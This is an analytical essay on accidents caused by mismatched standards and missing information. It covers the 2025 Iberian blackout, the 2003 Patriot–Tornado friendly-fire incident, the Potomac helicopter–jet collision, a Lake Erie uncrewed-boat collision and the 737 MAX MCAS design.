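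Automatic switching with the old limit looks somewhat better. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 devices of this general kind to switch automatically in quick succession, which helped to prevent a collapse. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the Spanish cascade, and 42% of the reactor capacity was unused, though those reactors may not have been in the right places. If engineers had based the automatic trigger on the 435 kV limit, the reactors near Granada and Badajoz would probably have stayed idle until it was too late. Automation would therefore have needed a lower trigger, which is also the main thing a lower limit provides.

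Neither weakness was enough to cause a blackout without the other factors. Both were present on 22 April 2025, when voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in under two minutes and passed 440 kV in places. A refinery and four solar plants disconnected, but the grid kept running.

Correct relay settings might have helped as much as either change. If the plants at Granada and Badajoz had stayed connected, operators would have had more time to reconnect reactors, and the limit would have mattered less.

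The comparison used for the two trains also shows that the trouble here was mainly the Spanish limit and its poor fit with Spanish rules for generators, and much less the difference at the border. Portugal kept to a stricter limit and still lost power. If it had adopted Spain's limit, the cascade would have unfolded in much the same way, since no Portuguese generator disconnected until 12:33:18. If Spain had adopted Portugal's limit, the margin would have been wider.

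### The grid operator and the generators blame each other

In response to the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) said that it "did not fail". It argues that it ran the grid within the rules, which require the grid to survive the loss of any single element, and that at least nine improper disconnections far exceeded that requirement. It also blames conventional generators for absorbing less reactive power than they should have, and cites simulations by panel members from outside the company in which the blackout does not happen if those generators absorb the required amount. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), the company said that its reactors had worked correctly but could not replace the dynamic control that generators should have provided.

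The panel did find that several large generators fell short of the Spanish rule, which required them to meet their reactive power target at least 75% of the time. But the rule was too weak to ensure that those generators could be relied on in an emergency. According to EPRI's review, it applied to five-minute samples over each hour, so a generator could miss its target for 15 minutes in every hour and still comply. The whole cascade took 84 seconds, so a generator could have contributed nothing during it without breaking the rule. The panel also noted that there was no financial penalty for breaking it.

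The generating companies say that Red Eléctrica had too few suitable plants running. Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned a study from three engineering professors at Comillas University in Madrid. Their summary, *Resumen del informe preliminar* (Rouco Rodríguez, Lobato Miguélez and Echavarren Cerezo, 2025), calculates how much renewable generation could disconnect before voltage reached the level at which relays act. For the Carmona substation, near Seville, it puts this margin at 2,964 MW before the switching between 12:00 and 12:30, and at 1,268 MW after it. It calculates that the margin would have been 2,758 MW if seven gas units had been running in Andalusia, as they were two days after the blackout, instead of one.

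These comparisons are useful, but the absolute figures are too generous because the professors assumed that relays act at 480 kV, whereas real plants disconnected at well under 440 kV. They also had to approximate the state of the grid because Red Eléctrica declined to release its data, citing confidentiality. The switching that cut the margin was meant to control the oscillations, which were also dangerous.

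A report for aelēc, the power companies' association, holds Red Eléctrica responsible for the blackout. According to Strategic Energy's *“The blackout could have been prevented,” states the latest aelėc report* (2025), the report calculated that Spain had only 60% of its usual margin for absorbing reactive power that day.

Red Eléctrica and the generators are each most persuasive about the other's share of the blame. Red Eléctrica is right that plants disconnected when they should not have, and the generators are right that the grid had little dynamic control to spare. Red Eléctrica also maintains that nothing noteworthy happened before noon, but the Spanish government's own committee (Gobierno de España) begins its account with unstable voltage in the preceding days and on the morning of the blackout. Missing data make some of this hard to settle. Gouverneur reports that the panel had significant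 difficulty getting good data from several Spanish generating and distribution companies.

The panel found that solar and wind plants took part in the cascade because of how the rules required them to operate and how their owners had set the relays. Its simulations also indicate that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines, would not have kept Spain synchronized with the European grid. These findings support the reply that Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, gave to commentators who blamed renewable energy itself: "the problem is not renewable energy, but voltage control", as Science Media Centre Spain reported.

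### What the panel recommended, and what has changed

The panel's main recommendations on voltage deal with the allocation and the limit together:

- Grid operators should switch shunt reactors automatically.
- Spain should keep its 400 kV grid strictly between 380 and 420 kV.
- Generators, including renewable ones, should respond to voltage wherever possible instead of running at a fixed power factor.
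- Grid operators should check that relays at power plants match the grid's requirements.

The technology for this already exists. France automates about half of its equipment of this type, according to EPRI's review. The review also warns that badly designed schemes can switch too often or overcorrect the voltage. Automatic reactors still only turn on and off, so they reduce but do not eliminate the need for generators that adjust continuously.

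The panel called its recommendations "voluntary in nature", and its mandate does not include checking whether anyone follows them. The quickest change came without them, when Red Eléctrica began running more gas plants to control voltage within days of the blackout. The Comillas professors found that voltage was behaving normally again by 5 May. This remedy is workable, but it means paying for plants that the market would not have chosen.

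Spain had also planned to start using renewable plants for voltage control in the last quarter of 2025. In March 2026, Red Eléctrica said that many of the panel's recommendations were already in place or under way, and that it would study whether the others were feasible. It did not say which recommendations were in each group, so it is unclear how many reactors now switch automatically and whether the 435 kV limit still applies. Red Eléctrica is also defending its own record, so it is not the best judge of either question.

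## When the decider lacks information another organisation holds

Spain's grid operators ran out of time, but they also could not see the small solar units that were helping to push up the voltage. Missing information played a larger part in three accidents, one involving a US missile battery, one an Army helicopter and one an uncrewed research boat. In each, someone had to decide without a fact that another organisation held or could easily have supplied.

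### Friend-or-foe identification

An air-defence crew usually sees a distant aircraft only as a symbol on a screen. Radar gives its position, height and speed but not whose side it is on, so armed forces also use identification friend or foe (IFF). The crew's equipment sends a radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft automatically returns the right reply. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of an RAF inquiry, mentions five modes of IFF. All coalition aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war used Mode 1, an unencrypted code. Mode 4 is encrypted, so it is much harder for an enemy to imitate.

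A correct transponder reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed or the aircraft and the crew querying it may have different codes. A crew that treats silent aircraft as enemies therefore depends on mechanics, signallers and planners in other units to keep every friendly aircraft replying.

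### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado that was descending towards its base at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and their screen showed it coming straight at them.

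The computer made this classification from the target's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad. The Tornado met them as soon as it began its descent. The RAF board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

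The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force, allowed them to fire in self-defence, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado by giving the computer time to reclassify it once its flight path changed. But a crew that holds fire against a real anti-radiation missile may be killed by it, so this crew needed some reason to doubt what the screen showed.

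The crew had to approve the shot and launch the missile, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the computer that had misclassified it.

Battalion headquarters could have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply.

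Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment either, perhaps because the poor connection to headquarters made them hard to get. The Mode 4 equipment was working but received no reply from the Tornado. Ground staff had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado replied to any IFF signal during the mission. It concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and that some such failures produced no warning in the cockpit.

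If the power supply did fail, the transponder would probably have been silent in Mode 1 as well, and loading the codes would not have helped. The codes could have saved the aircraft only if the fault was confined to Mode 4. The board was suitably cautious about Mode 1, concluding only that the missing codes made the accident more likely. It was much firmer about Mode 4, concluding that a reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

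### Three official accounts of one shot

The board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them. Five concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's faulty IFF, the planning of routes and airspace, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

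US Central Command, which ran the war, published a much shorter account. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures and rules of engagement, found no negligence, and disciplined nobody.

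Central Command and the Ministry of Defence both accepted that the crew had followed their rules. Of their published accounts, only the Ministry's summary treats those rules as part of the cause. The full American investigation may have covered more than Central Command's press release did. Still, anyone who read only the release would think that a broken British transponder explained the accident, when it was one of eight factors.

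A third body, the Defense Science Board, largely agreed with the British. The board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its Patriot review in January 2005. The review covered this accident and two others, including one in which a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter. The panel found that Mode 4 worked poorly, as earlier exercises had shown, and that units lacked a reliable shared picture of the airspace. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation. Engineers had designed the system for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraqi forces launched nine ballistic missile attacks. The panel wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

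With so few real threats, even a small error rate is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile wrongly matched one friendly sortie in 10,000. Over 41,000 sorties, they would produce about four false alarms. If the enemy fired no such missiles, every alarm would be false, however well the criteria had performed in tests. The crew's training had focused on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms, so they were poorly prepared for the most likely kind of alarm.

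The standards were inconsistent mainly because they left things out. Planners had published heights and speeds for aircraft returning to Ali Al Salem without considering where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. The Patriot criteria made too little allowance for a friendly aircraft descending to land. The Tornado's crew and the Patriot crew each followed their own procedures, just as both trains obeyed their own signals in the earlier example. There were procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but its crew could use them only if they knew about the failure.

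The command structure made it easy to leave such a gap. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's batteries. Both headquarters had liaison staff, but the board still found a breakdown in planning and communication. By listing it as contributory, investigators tied the gap to the outcome fairly strongly. The missing Mode 1 codes were a difference in practice, since every coalition aircraft used Mode 1 but this battery could not check it. Their link to the outcome is weaker, for the reason already given.

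Britain and the United States could have closed this gap without adopting identical rules. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF by radio with a control authority after take-off, and that cockpits have a warning for every type of IFF failure. Either measure would have alerted the Tornado's crew to their IFF failure while they could still act on it.

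### A helicopter route beneath a runway approach

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its investigation a year later. Its *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists first in the probable cause the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, followed by the agency's failure to review its routes or act on warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots' eyesight.

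Helicopter Route 4 ran along the east bank of the river, beneath the approach to runway 33, and had a ceiling of 200 feet. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy told Congress that investigators had calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet beneath a jet on the normal approach, with an even smaller gap farther out over the river.

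Pilots and altimeters are not accurate enough to keep a helicopter reliably within 75 feet of its intended height. Army standards and the FAA's standards for commercial pilots both allowed a pilot to stray 100 feet above or below that height, and permitted errors in the altimeter system could together add more than 100 feet. Army procedures required helicopters to stay at least 100 feet above the ground, which left crews on this stretch only 100 feet between that minimum and the ceiling. Of the 523 helicopter flights that investigators examined there, 49% went above the ceiling at some point.

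The Black Hawk hit the jet at about 278 feet, but its altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew would have seen roughly 180 feet and believed they were within the 200-foot limit. At exactly 200 feet they would have been about 78 feet lower, which might have been enough to miss the jet but would not have been a sensible margin.

The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart. Its officials described such routes as recommended paths that made traffic easier to manage. But the chart labelled the altitudes "maximum" in some places and "recommended" in others, and three pilots from the helicopter's battalion told investigators they had assumed the altitudes kept them clear of jets. Of the four pilots investigators interviewed from the jet's airline, two did not know the helicopter routes existed.

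This danger was well known locally before the accident. After a near miss in almost the same place in 2013, controllers at the airport tower formed a group that proposed moving or removing this part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. They recalled getting little explanation of why senior managers did not adopt it. The group also asked to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, partly because it used that term for places on the ground. FAA orders required a yearly review of the route chart, but the agency could not produce records of any reviews. Radar data from January 2018 to February 2025 show 348 occasions when an aeroplane and a helicopter on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1 came within 500 feet of each other.

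The main defect therefore lay within one agency, the FAA, which was responsible for both the runway approach and the helicopter route. In its design criteria, the FAA warned against altitudes that would put helicopters in the wake of large aircraft, but the criteria did not ensure vertical separation from approach paths. The NTSB has since recommended that they do. The FAA did not need the Army's agreement to fix this. On 14 March 2025, six weeks after the accident, it removed this section of the route from its charts.

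### Separation by eyesight

With so little vertical space, controllers needed another way to keep the aircraft apart. Controllers at Reagan National usually relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and becomes responsible for avoiding it. Visual separation has no minimum distance, whereas controllers in that airspace would otherwise have had to keep a helicopter and an airliner at least one and a half miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically.

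This moves the decision from a controller with a radar display to a pilot looking through a windscreen. Fitts and colleagues wrote in 1951 that the best-informed person should decide, and here the pilot was often much the worse informed of the two. The Black Hawk crew lost several pieces of information in the last two minutes:

| Time before the collision | What happened | What the crews lacked |
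|---|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | The controller tells the helicopter about a CRJ, the type of regional jet, "circling to runway three three" | Radio interference removes "circling" |
| Seconds later | The helicopter's instructor says he has the traffic in sight, and the controller approves visual separation | The jet is one of five points of light to the south |
| 20 seconds | The controller asks if the helicopter has the CRJ in sight | He does not say where to look |
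| 19 seconds | TCAS in the jet announces "traffic, traffic" | The announcement does not include a direction |
| 17 seconds | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the CRJ | Someone in the helicopter presses a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocks most of it |
| 6 seconds | The instructor asks the pilot to "come left" | He probably thinks the jet is on the right |

The instructor answered the first call almost at once and never pointed the jet out to the pilot. Investigators concluded that he had not positively identified the jet and had probably mistaken another aircraft for it. Only 5% to 7% of northbound arrivals in the previous year had landed on runway 33, so he had good reason to expect jets on the right, lined up for runway 1. In the last 30 seconds, the jet was ahead of him but outside the field of view of his night-vision goggles when he looked straight ahead.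 It was also on a collision course, so it hardly appeared to move against the city lights.

The jet's crew were also poorly informed. The controller never warned them about the helicopter, and they could not hear its transmissions because helicopters used a separate frequency. They could hear the controller's side of the conversation, which may have reassured them that the helicopter had them in sight. TCAS does not issue climb or descend instructions to a descending aircraft at such a low altitude, and the airline had trained its crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic warning alone.

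Staffing and workload in the tower are the best rival explanation. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, up to 12 aircraft at once, although enough staff were present to split the job. Investigators thought a separate helicopter controller might have given a better and earlier warning. The controller had about 20 seconds to pass on information that the pilots needed, but he was busy and asked a quicker question instead. Investigators concluded that if he had issued a standard safety alert, with the other aircraft's position and a clear instruction, either crew could have acted in time to avoid the collision.

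In practice, visual separation had also drifted from the rules. The FAA required pilots to identify an aircraft before they asked to separate themselves from it. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered "traffic in sight" before he had seen the traffic if he knew it was far away. Controllers had no way to tell whether a pilot who gave that answer had seen the aircraft. Investigators found that this drift had made a collision more likely, and the NTSB called the helicopter crew's lack of effective visual separation a cause of the accident.

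### Why the helicopter was not broadcasting

IFF and radar transponders reply to signals from other systems, while Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) transmits without a request. An aircraft with ADS-B Out determines its own position, usually from satellite signals, and broadcasts it about once a second. An aircraft with ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and can show nearby traffic on a screen or sound an alert. Since January 2020 the FAA has required ADS-B Out in the airspace around the busiest American airports, but not ADS-B In.

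The Black Hawk was not broadcasting ADS-B Out, though its crew probably meant to. About eight minutes before the collision, they switched the transponder to Mode S, which should have turned ADS-B Out on. They were not required to broadcast. Federal rules excuse military aircraft from ADS-B Out on sensitive government missions, and the Pentagon counted this flight as sensitive because of its route and landing sites.

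The helicopter's ADS-B broadcast did not work because the broadcast function was off and the transponder's time source was set incorrectly. At least one of those settings had probably been wrong since the Army installed the unit in April 2023, because no ADS-B broadcast from the helicopter was recorded after that. A test after installation should have caught the problem. The Army had no routine check that would have found it later. Investigators also found incorrect time settings on several other helicopters in the same battalion.

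The crew also broke an Army procedure against changing transponder modes in flight. The brigade's commander testified that the procedure was meant to keep crews from looking down for too long, although the change took only two button presses. A crew that finished a sensitive mission and flew on through busy airspace could not obey both this procedure and the FAA's rule.

Investigators concluded that the missing broadcast "did not contribute" to the accident, because the controller could still see the helicopter on radar and the jet had no ADS-B In to receive a broadcast. A broadcast would not have appreciably changed the timing of the controller's conflict alert either.

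According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a suitable ADS-B In system could have given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the warning they received. In the simulation behind this figure, the alert also included the helicopter's direction, height and distance. But the Army helicopter's transponder would also have had to work, unless a ground station relayed the helicopter's radar position.

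The helicopter pilots had almost no chance of using the ADS-B traffic information that their tablets could display. In a simulation, a tablet gave an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But the pilots probably had their tablets strapped to their thighs, the sound did not reach their helmets, and other pilots in the brigade said they rarely looked at tablets when flying low along these routes.

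For years, the NTSB had been asking the FAA to require ADS-B In. In November 2024, two months before the accident, the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. The NTSB listed both the limits of the aircraft's alerting systems and the FAA's failure to act on its recommendation as contributing factors. At the hearing, an FAA official said the agency now supported the requirement.

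### Where FAA and Army rules failed to fit

| Subject | FAA rule or practice | Army rule or practice | Kind of inconsistency | Investigators' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position broadcasts | Required near busy airports, except on sensitive missions | No change of transponder mode in flight | Contradiction, on flights that stop being sensitive | Did not contribute |
| Purpose of route altitudes | Not meant to separate traffic | Some pilots assumed they did | Difference in practice | A safety problem, but not listed as a cause |
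| Altimeter error | Route ceilings made no allowance for it | Pilots did not know how large it could be | Gap | The Army's part was causal |
| "Traffic in sight" | Identify the aircraft first | Some pilots answered first | Difference in practice | Causal |
| Near misses | Data in several systems, with little sharing | Few pilot reports and no monitoring of flight data | Gap | Contributing |

Differences in what pilots believed a chart meant and in what they said on the radio contributed to the accident, as did the failure to compare certain records. The only outright contradiction between the two organisations had no effect on it.

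The last of these kept the Army from learning how often its helicopters came close to airliners. When a helicopter without TCAS sets off a TCAS order in a jet, the helicopter's pilot may never find out. The FAA had no established process for telling the people involved. The Army did not take part in the main national programme for sharing flight safety data, and pilots in the brigade involved had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. One other helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off these orders, so telling operators can prompt some of them to act.

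The Army finished its own investigation in May 2026. Reuters obtained the report in October, and Claims Journal ran the story as *Army Report Cites Systematic Failures in Helicopter And Jet Collision That Killed* (2026). The Army called the two broken radio transmissions the key factor, and faulted FAA controllers for non-standard terminology and incomplete traffic advisories. It also admitted that improper maintenance had kept the helicopter from broadcasting, that crews had often failed to fly their minimum hours, and that an Army working group with the FAA "did not discuss airspace violations, near-miss reports, or pilot deviations."

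The two investigations agree on most of the facts but disagree about which mattered most, and the NTSB's ranking is more convincing. If both radio calls had come through clearly, the crew might have found the jet in time, but the next crew would still have had 75 feet of clearance and an altimeter that could be wrong by more than that. Investigators were also more cautious about the first call, writing only that the word "circling" would "possibly" have alerted the instructor. A microphone press inside the helicopter blocked the second call. The Army was also a party to the accident and has an interest in an explanation that starts with air traffic control.

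The Army reported that it had inspected the transponders on all 3,600 of its helicopters by July 2025. In October 2026 it was still seeking an agreement to share data with the FAA, and Congress was still debating the competing aviation safety bills that the House and Senate had passed.

### An uncrewed boat on Lake Erie

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motorboat travelling at about 20 knots ran over a small uncrewed research vessel on Lake Erie. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean agency, was using the vessel to collect water samples. The boat's operator suffered minor injuries, and the damage came to about $286,000, mostly from the loss of the research vessel. This was a minor accident compared with the other two.

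The research vessel was in a mode that kept it within 150 feet of a chosen position. Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, reports that it could return to its position automatically but could not assess nearby traffic or steer clear of it. A remote pilot on shore had the authority to move the vessel but could not see that it needed to move. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026) reports that the pilot was working from home with the vessel's navigation cameras switched off.

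The motorboat's operator could have turned away, but he never saw the vessel. About a foot of its hull showed above the water, in waves of around three feet. It had no horn, and its fibreglass hull would have been hard to find on radar. It broadcast its position over AIS, the automatic identification system, which ships use much as aircraft use ADS-B. But The Maritime Executive notes that the motorboat was running without AIS, radar or a chart plotter, which was legal for a boat of its size. As in Washington, the broadcast was useless because the other side had no receiver.

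In October 2026 the NTSB concluded that the uncrewed vessel was too hard to detect and that passive monitoring from shore was not enough in an area full of pleasure boats. It also found no industry-wide standards for such vessels' visibility, collision avoidance or safe navigation in US inland and territorial waters. The US Coast Guard had drafted guidance on uncrewed vessels in September 2020 and had been working on a second document since July 2021. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, quotes the NTSB's finding that neither had been published. Two days after the collision, the Coast Guard was asking for details of the vessel's lighting and collision-avoidance system, according to a NOAA incident notice (2024). Any investigator might ask for these details, but the Coast Guard had no national standard to compare the answers with.

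This inconsistency was a gap in the standards. Rules for crewed boats assume that someone on board is keeping a lookout, and nobody had settled what should replace that person. The investigators tied the collision directly to the poor monitoring and visibility, and used the missing standards mainly to support their recommendations. The missing standards had a weaker link to the collision because NOAA could have switched on the cameras and told its pilot to watch them without waiting for the Coast Guard. The NTSB recommended that NOAA match its remote monitoring to what each vessel can do by itself, and that the Coast Guard write national standards into federal regulations.

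## When designers assume a response that crews do not give

Like the Patriot and Black Hawk crews, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners lacked facts they needed. But their trouble began years before the flights, when engineers estimated how quickly a crew would react to a fault and designed the aircraft around that estimate. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board.

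### How MCAS worked

The MAX updates a 1960s airliner design with new engines. Their larger housings push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is already high. If it gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down when the angle is high by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust the stabilizer themselves with switches on the control wheel. This is called trimming, and it saves them from constantly pushing or pulling on the control column.

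The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked:

1. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed an angle of attack above a threshold.
2. It moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, for nine or ten seconds in the accidents.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches.
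4. If the reading was still high five seconds after they stopped trimming, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and it could repeat the cycle indefinitely. The pilots could override it for only five seconds. To stop it for good, they had to move two cutout switches, which also disconnected their own electric trim, the quickest way to undo what MCAS had already done. They then had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

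MCAS also moved the stabilizer faster than the pilots' switches could. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, gives the rates as 0.27 degrees per second for MCAS and 0.2 for electric trim with the flaps up. At those rates, a pilot must hold the switch for 13.5 seconds to undo ten seconds of MCAS movement.

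### What the crews had to recognise

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off, the captain's stick shaker started vibrating his control column, falsely warning of a stall. His speed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back up, and MCAS started again. They then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive, but retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew trimmed back far enough each time until the last few activations.

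Boeing expected pilots to treat unwanted MCAS activity as a runaway stabilizer, a fault with a procedure that 737 pilots already knew. The procedure required them to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, move the cutout switches and trim by hand. Boeing had reasoned that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway, but the movement MCAS caused stopped whenever they trimmed, then came back.

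Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it reproduced only the movement of the stabilizer, not the sensor fault that might cause it. The test therefore left out much of what the accident crews faced:

| Sign of trouble | In Boeing's simulator test | On the accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilizer moves without a command | Yes | Yes |
| Control column needs more force | Yes | Yes |
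| Stick shaker warns of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alerts say that speed and altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

The same Lion Air aircraft had flown with the same fault the day before and landed safely. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to regain control. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off again. The flight shows that the procedure could work, but it is poor evidence that two pilots could be relied on to find it quickly, because a third pilot helped this crew.

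### Four seconds

Under FAA guidance for test flights, pilots often allow one second to recognise a malfunction and another three to start responding before they correct a fault they have deliberately introduced. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to assume the same times for ordinary crews when designing aircraft. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer a little over one degree in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

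| Situation | Duration | Stabilizer movement |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's test of flying out of trim | 3 seconds at 0.2° per second | 0.6° |
| Assumed response to an MCAS fault | 4 seconds at 0.27° per second | About 1.1° |
| First MCAS movement, Ethiopian flight | 9 seconds at the same rate | About 2.4° |
| First MCAS movement, Lion Air flight | 10 seconds at the same rate | About 2.7° |

Neither crew interrupted the first movement. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain began to trim about three seconds after it ended, and the crew discussed the cutout switches only after a second movement. At least 17 seconds, more than four times the assumed response time, must have passed between the starts of the two movements, even without counting the time the captain spent trimming.

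The panel traced the three-second figure back to guidance on autopilots from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. It found no studies supporting the figure for today's aircraft. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so nobody had to show that one second was long enough. Bainbridge had warned more than 30 years earlier that automation leaves people to take over suddenly, with little practice.

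Because Boeing expected crews to respond promptly and correctly, it classified unwanted MCAS activity in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. A catastrophic rating would have made it very hard to justify relying on one sensor.

Boeing had some warning before the first crash that the rating was too low. One of its test pilots had responded slowly to an MCAS fault in a simulator, and an internal document recorded that a delay of more than ten seconds could be catastrophic. A slide in the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing quotes the document.

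### The checks that the FAA left to Boeing

The FAA delegates some of the testing of new aircraft to manufacturers. According to the Anchorage Daily News' *FAA to face scrutiny over safety requirements* (2019), a reprinted Washington Post story, Congress ordered the agency in 2003 to delegate more of this work, and Boeing received its authority in 2009. One Boeing engineer would test a system, and another would certify on the government's behalf that it met the rules. A former FAA official defended the arrangement, saying he had once supervised 45 contract inspectors and could not spend much time with any of them.

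Government auditors had criticised the FAA's oversight in 2011 and twice more before the first MAX left the factory. They found that the people authorised to sign off safety matters often spent their time on low-risk ones. The Seattle Times found that FAA managers had pushed the agency's engineers to delegate safety assessments to Boeing and approve the results quickly (reporting reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb*, 2020).

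The Joint Authorities Technical Review was more measured, saying that most aviation authorities delegate and that the extent of delegation does not compromise safety if the authority stays sufficiently involved. On the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. The panel also heard of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA.

After the first crash, FAA engineers searched their files and realised that they did not fully understand MCAS, The Bulletin's *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis* (2019) reports. Boeing had spread its description of the system over many documents and sent them to separate groups within the FAA. Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds without consistently updating the safety analysis. Treating MCAS as new or novel would have required close FAA involvement,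 but Boeing did not do so because a similar system already existed, according to The Daily Herald's *After Lion Air crash Boeing upheld its flight control system*.

The panel thought that FAA specialists would probably have demanded a separate review if they had known the details, and that this review would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' normal pitch control. That is plausible, but FAA engineers would have worked from the same four-second guidance, so more government inspectors would have helped only if one of them had questioned that number.

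The FAA's standards also conflicted with each other. Its regulation required the approved flight manual to contain the normal and emergency procedures, while its guidance let Boeing put most of them in a separate operating manual, which Boeing could change without FAA approval. The draft of the operating manual described MCAS until Boeing removed the description around early 2016. As a result, the FAA board that set training requirements was not fully aware of MCAS and could not judge what pilots needed to know about it.

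### What Brazil required and the FAA did not

Brazil treated MCAS as a training difference and the FAA did not, according to both regulators' documents, which The Washington Post obtained. The FAA's 53-page report on MAX training did not mention MCAS, and the agency's test pilots wrote in the section for unusual handling characteristics that there were none. Brazil's report listed more than 60 changes that pilots had to learn, including MCAS.

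In March 2019, the Brazilian regulator, ANAC, confirmed that its January 2018 evaluation had called for MCAS training and that airlines had to show evidence of that training before they could fly the aircraft. ANAC had good reason to publicise this after two crashes, but the Post had seen the original evaluation.

The requirement was modest, though. Pilots at Gol, the only Brazilian airline with the MAX, took a self-guided computer course, and ANAC also recommended two supervised flights. Gol had no MAX crash, but that is weak evidence that the training worked, since there is no sign that any of its crews faced the same fault.

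Open Oregon's *Behind the Lion Air Crash Tech Writing Ethics* (2022) reproduces a press account in which a pilot familiar with the process said that European officials at first disagreed with the FAA about the need for more training but eventually went along. The FAA had itself raised a related concern that the combined effect of many small changes might require more than computer-based training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent and that the guidance did not require anyone to consider combined effects. The FAA accepted this argument in January 2016.

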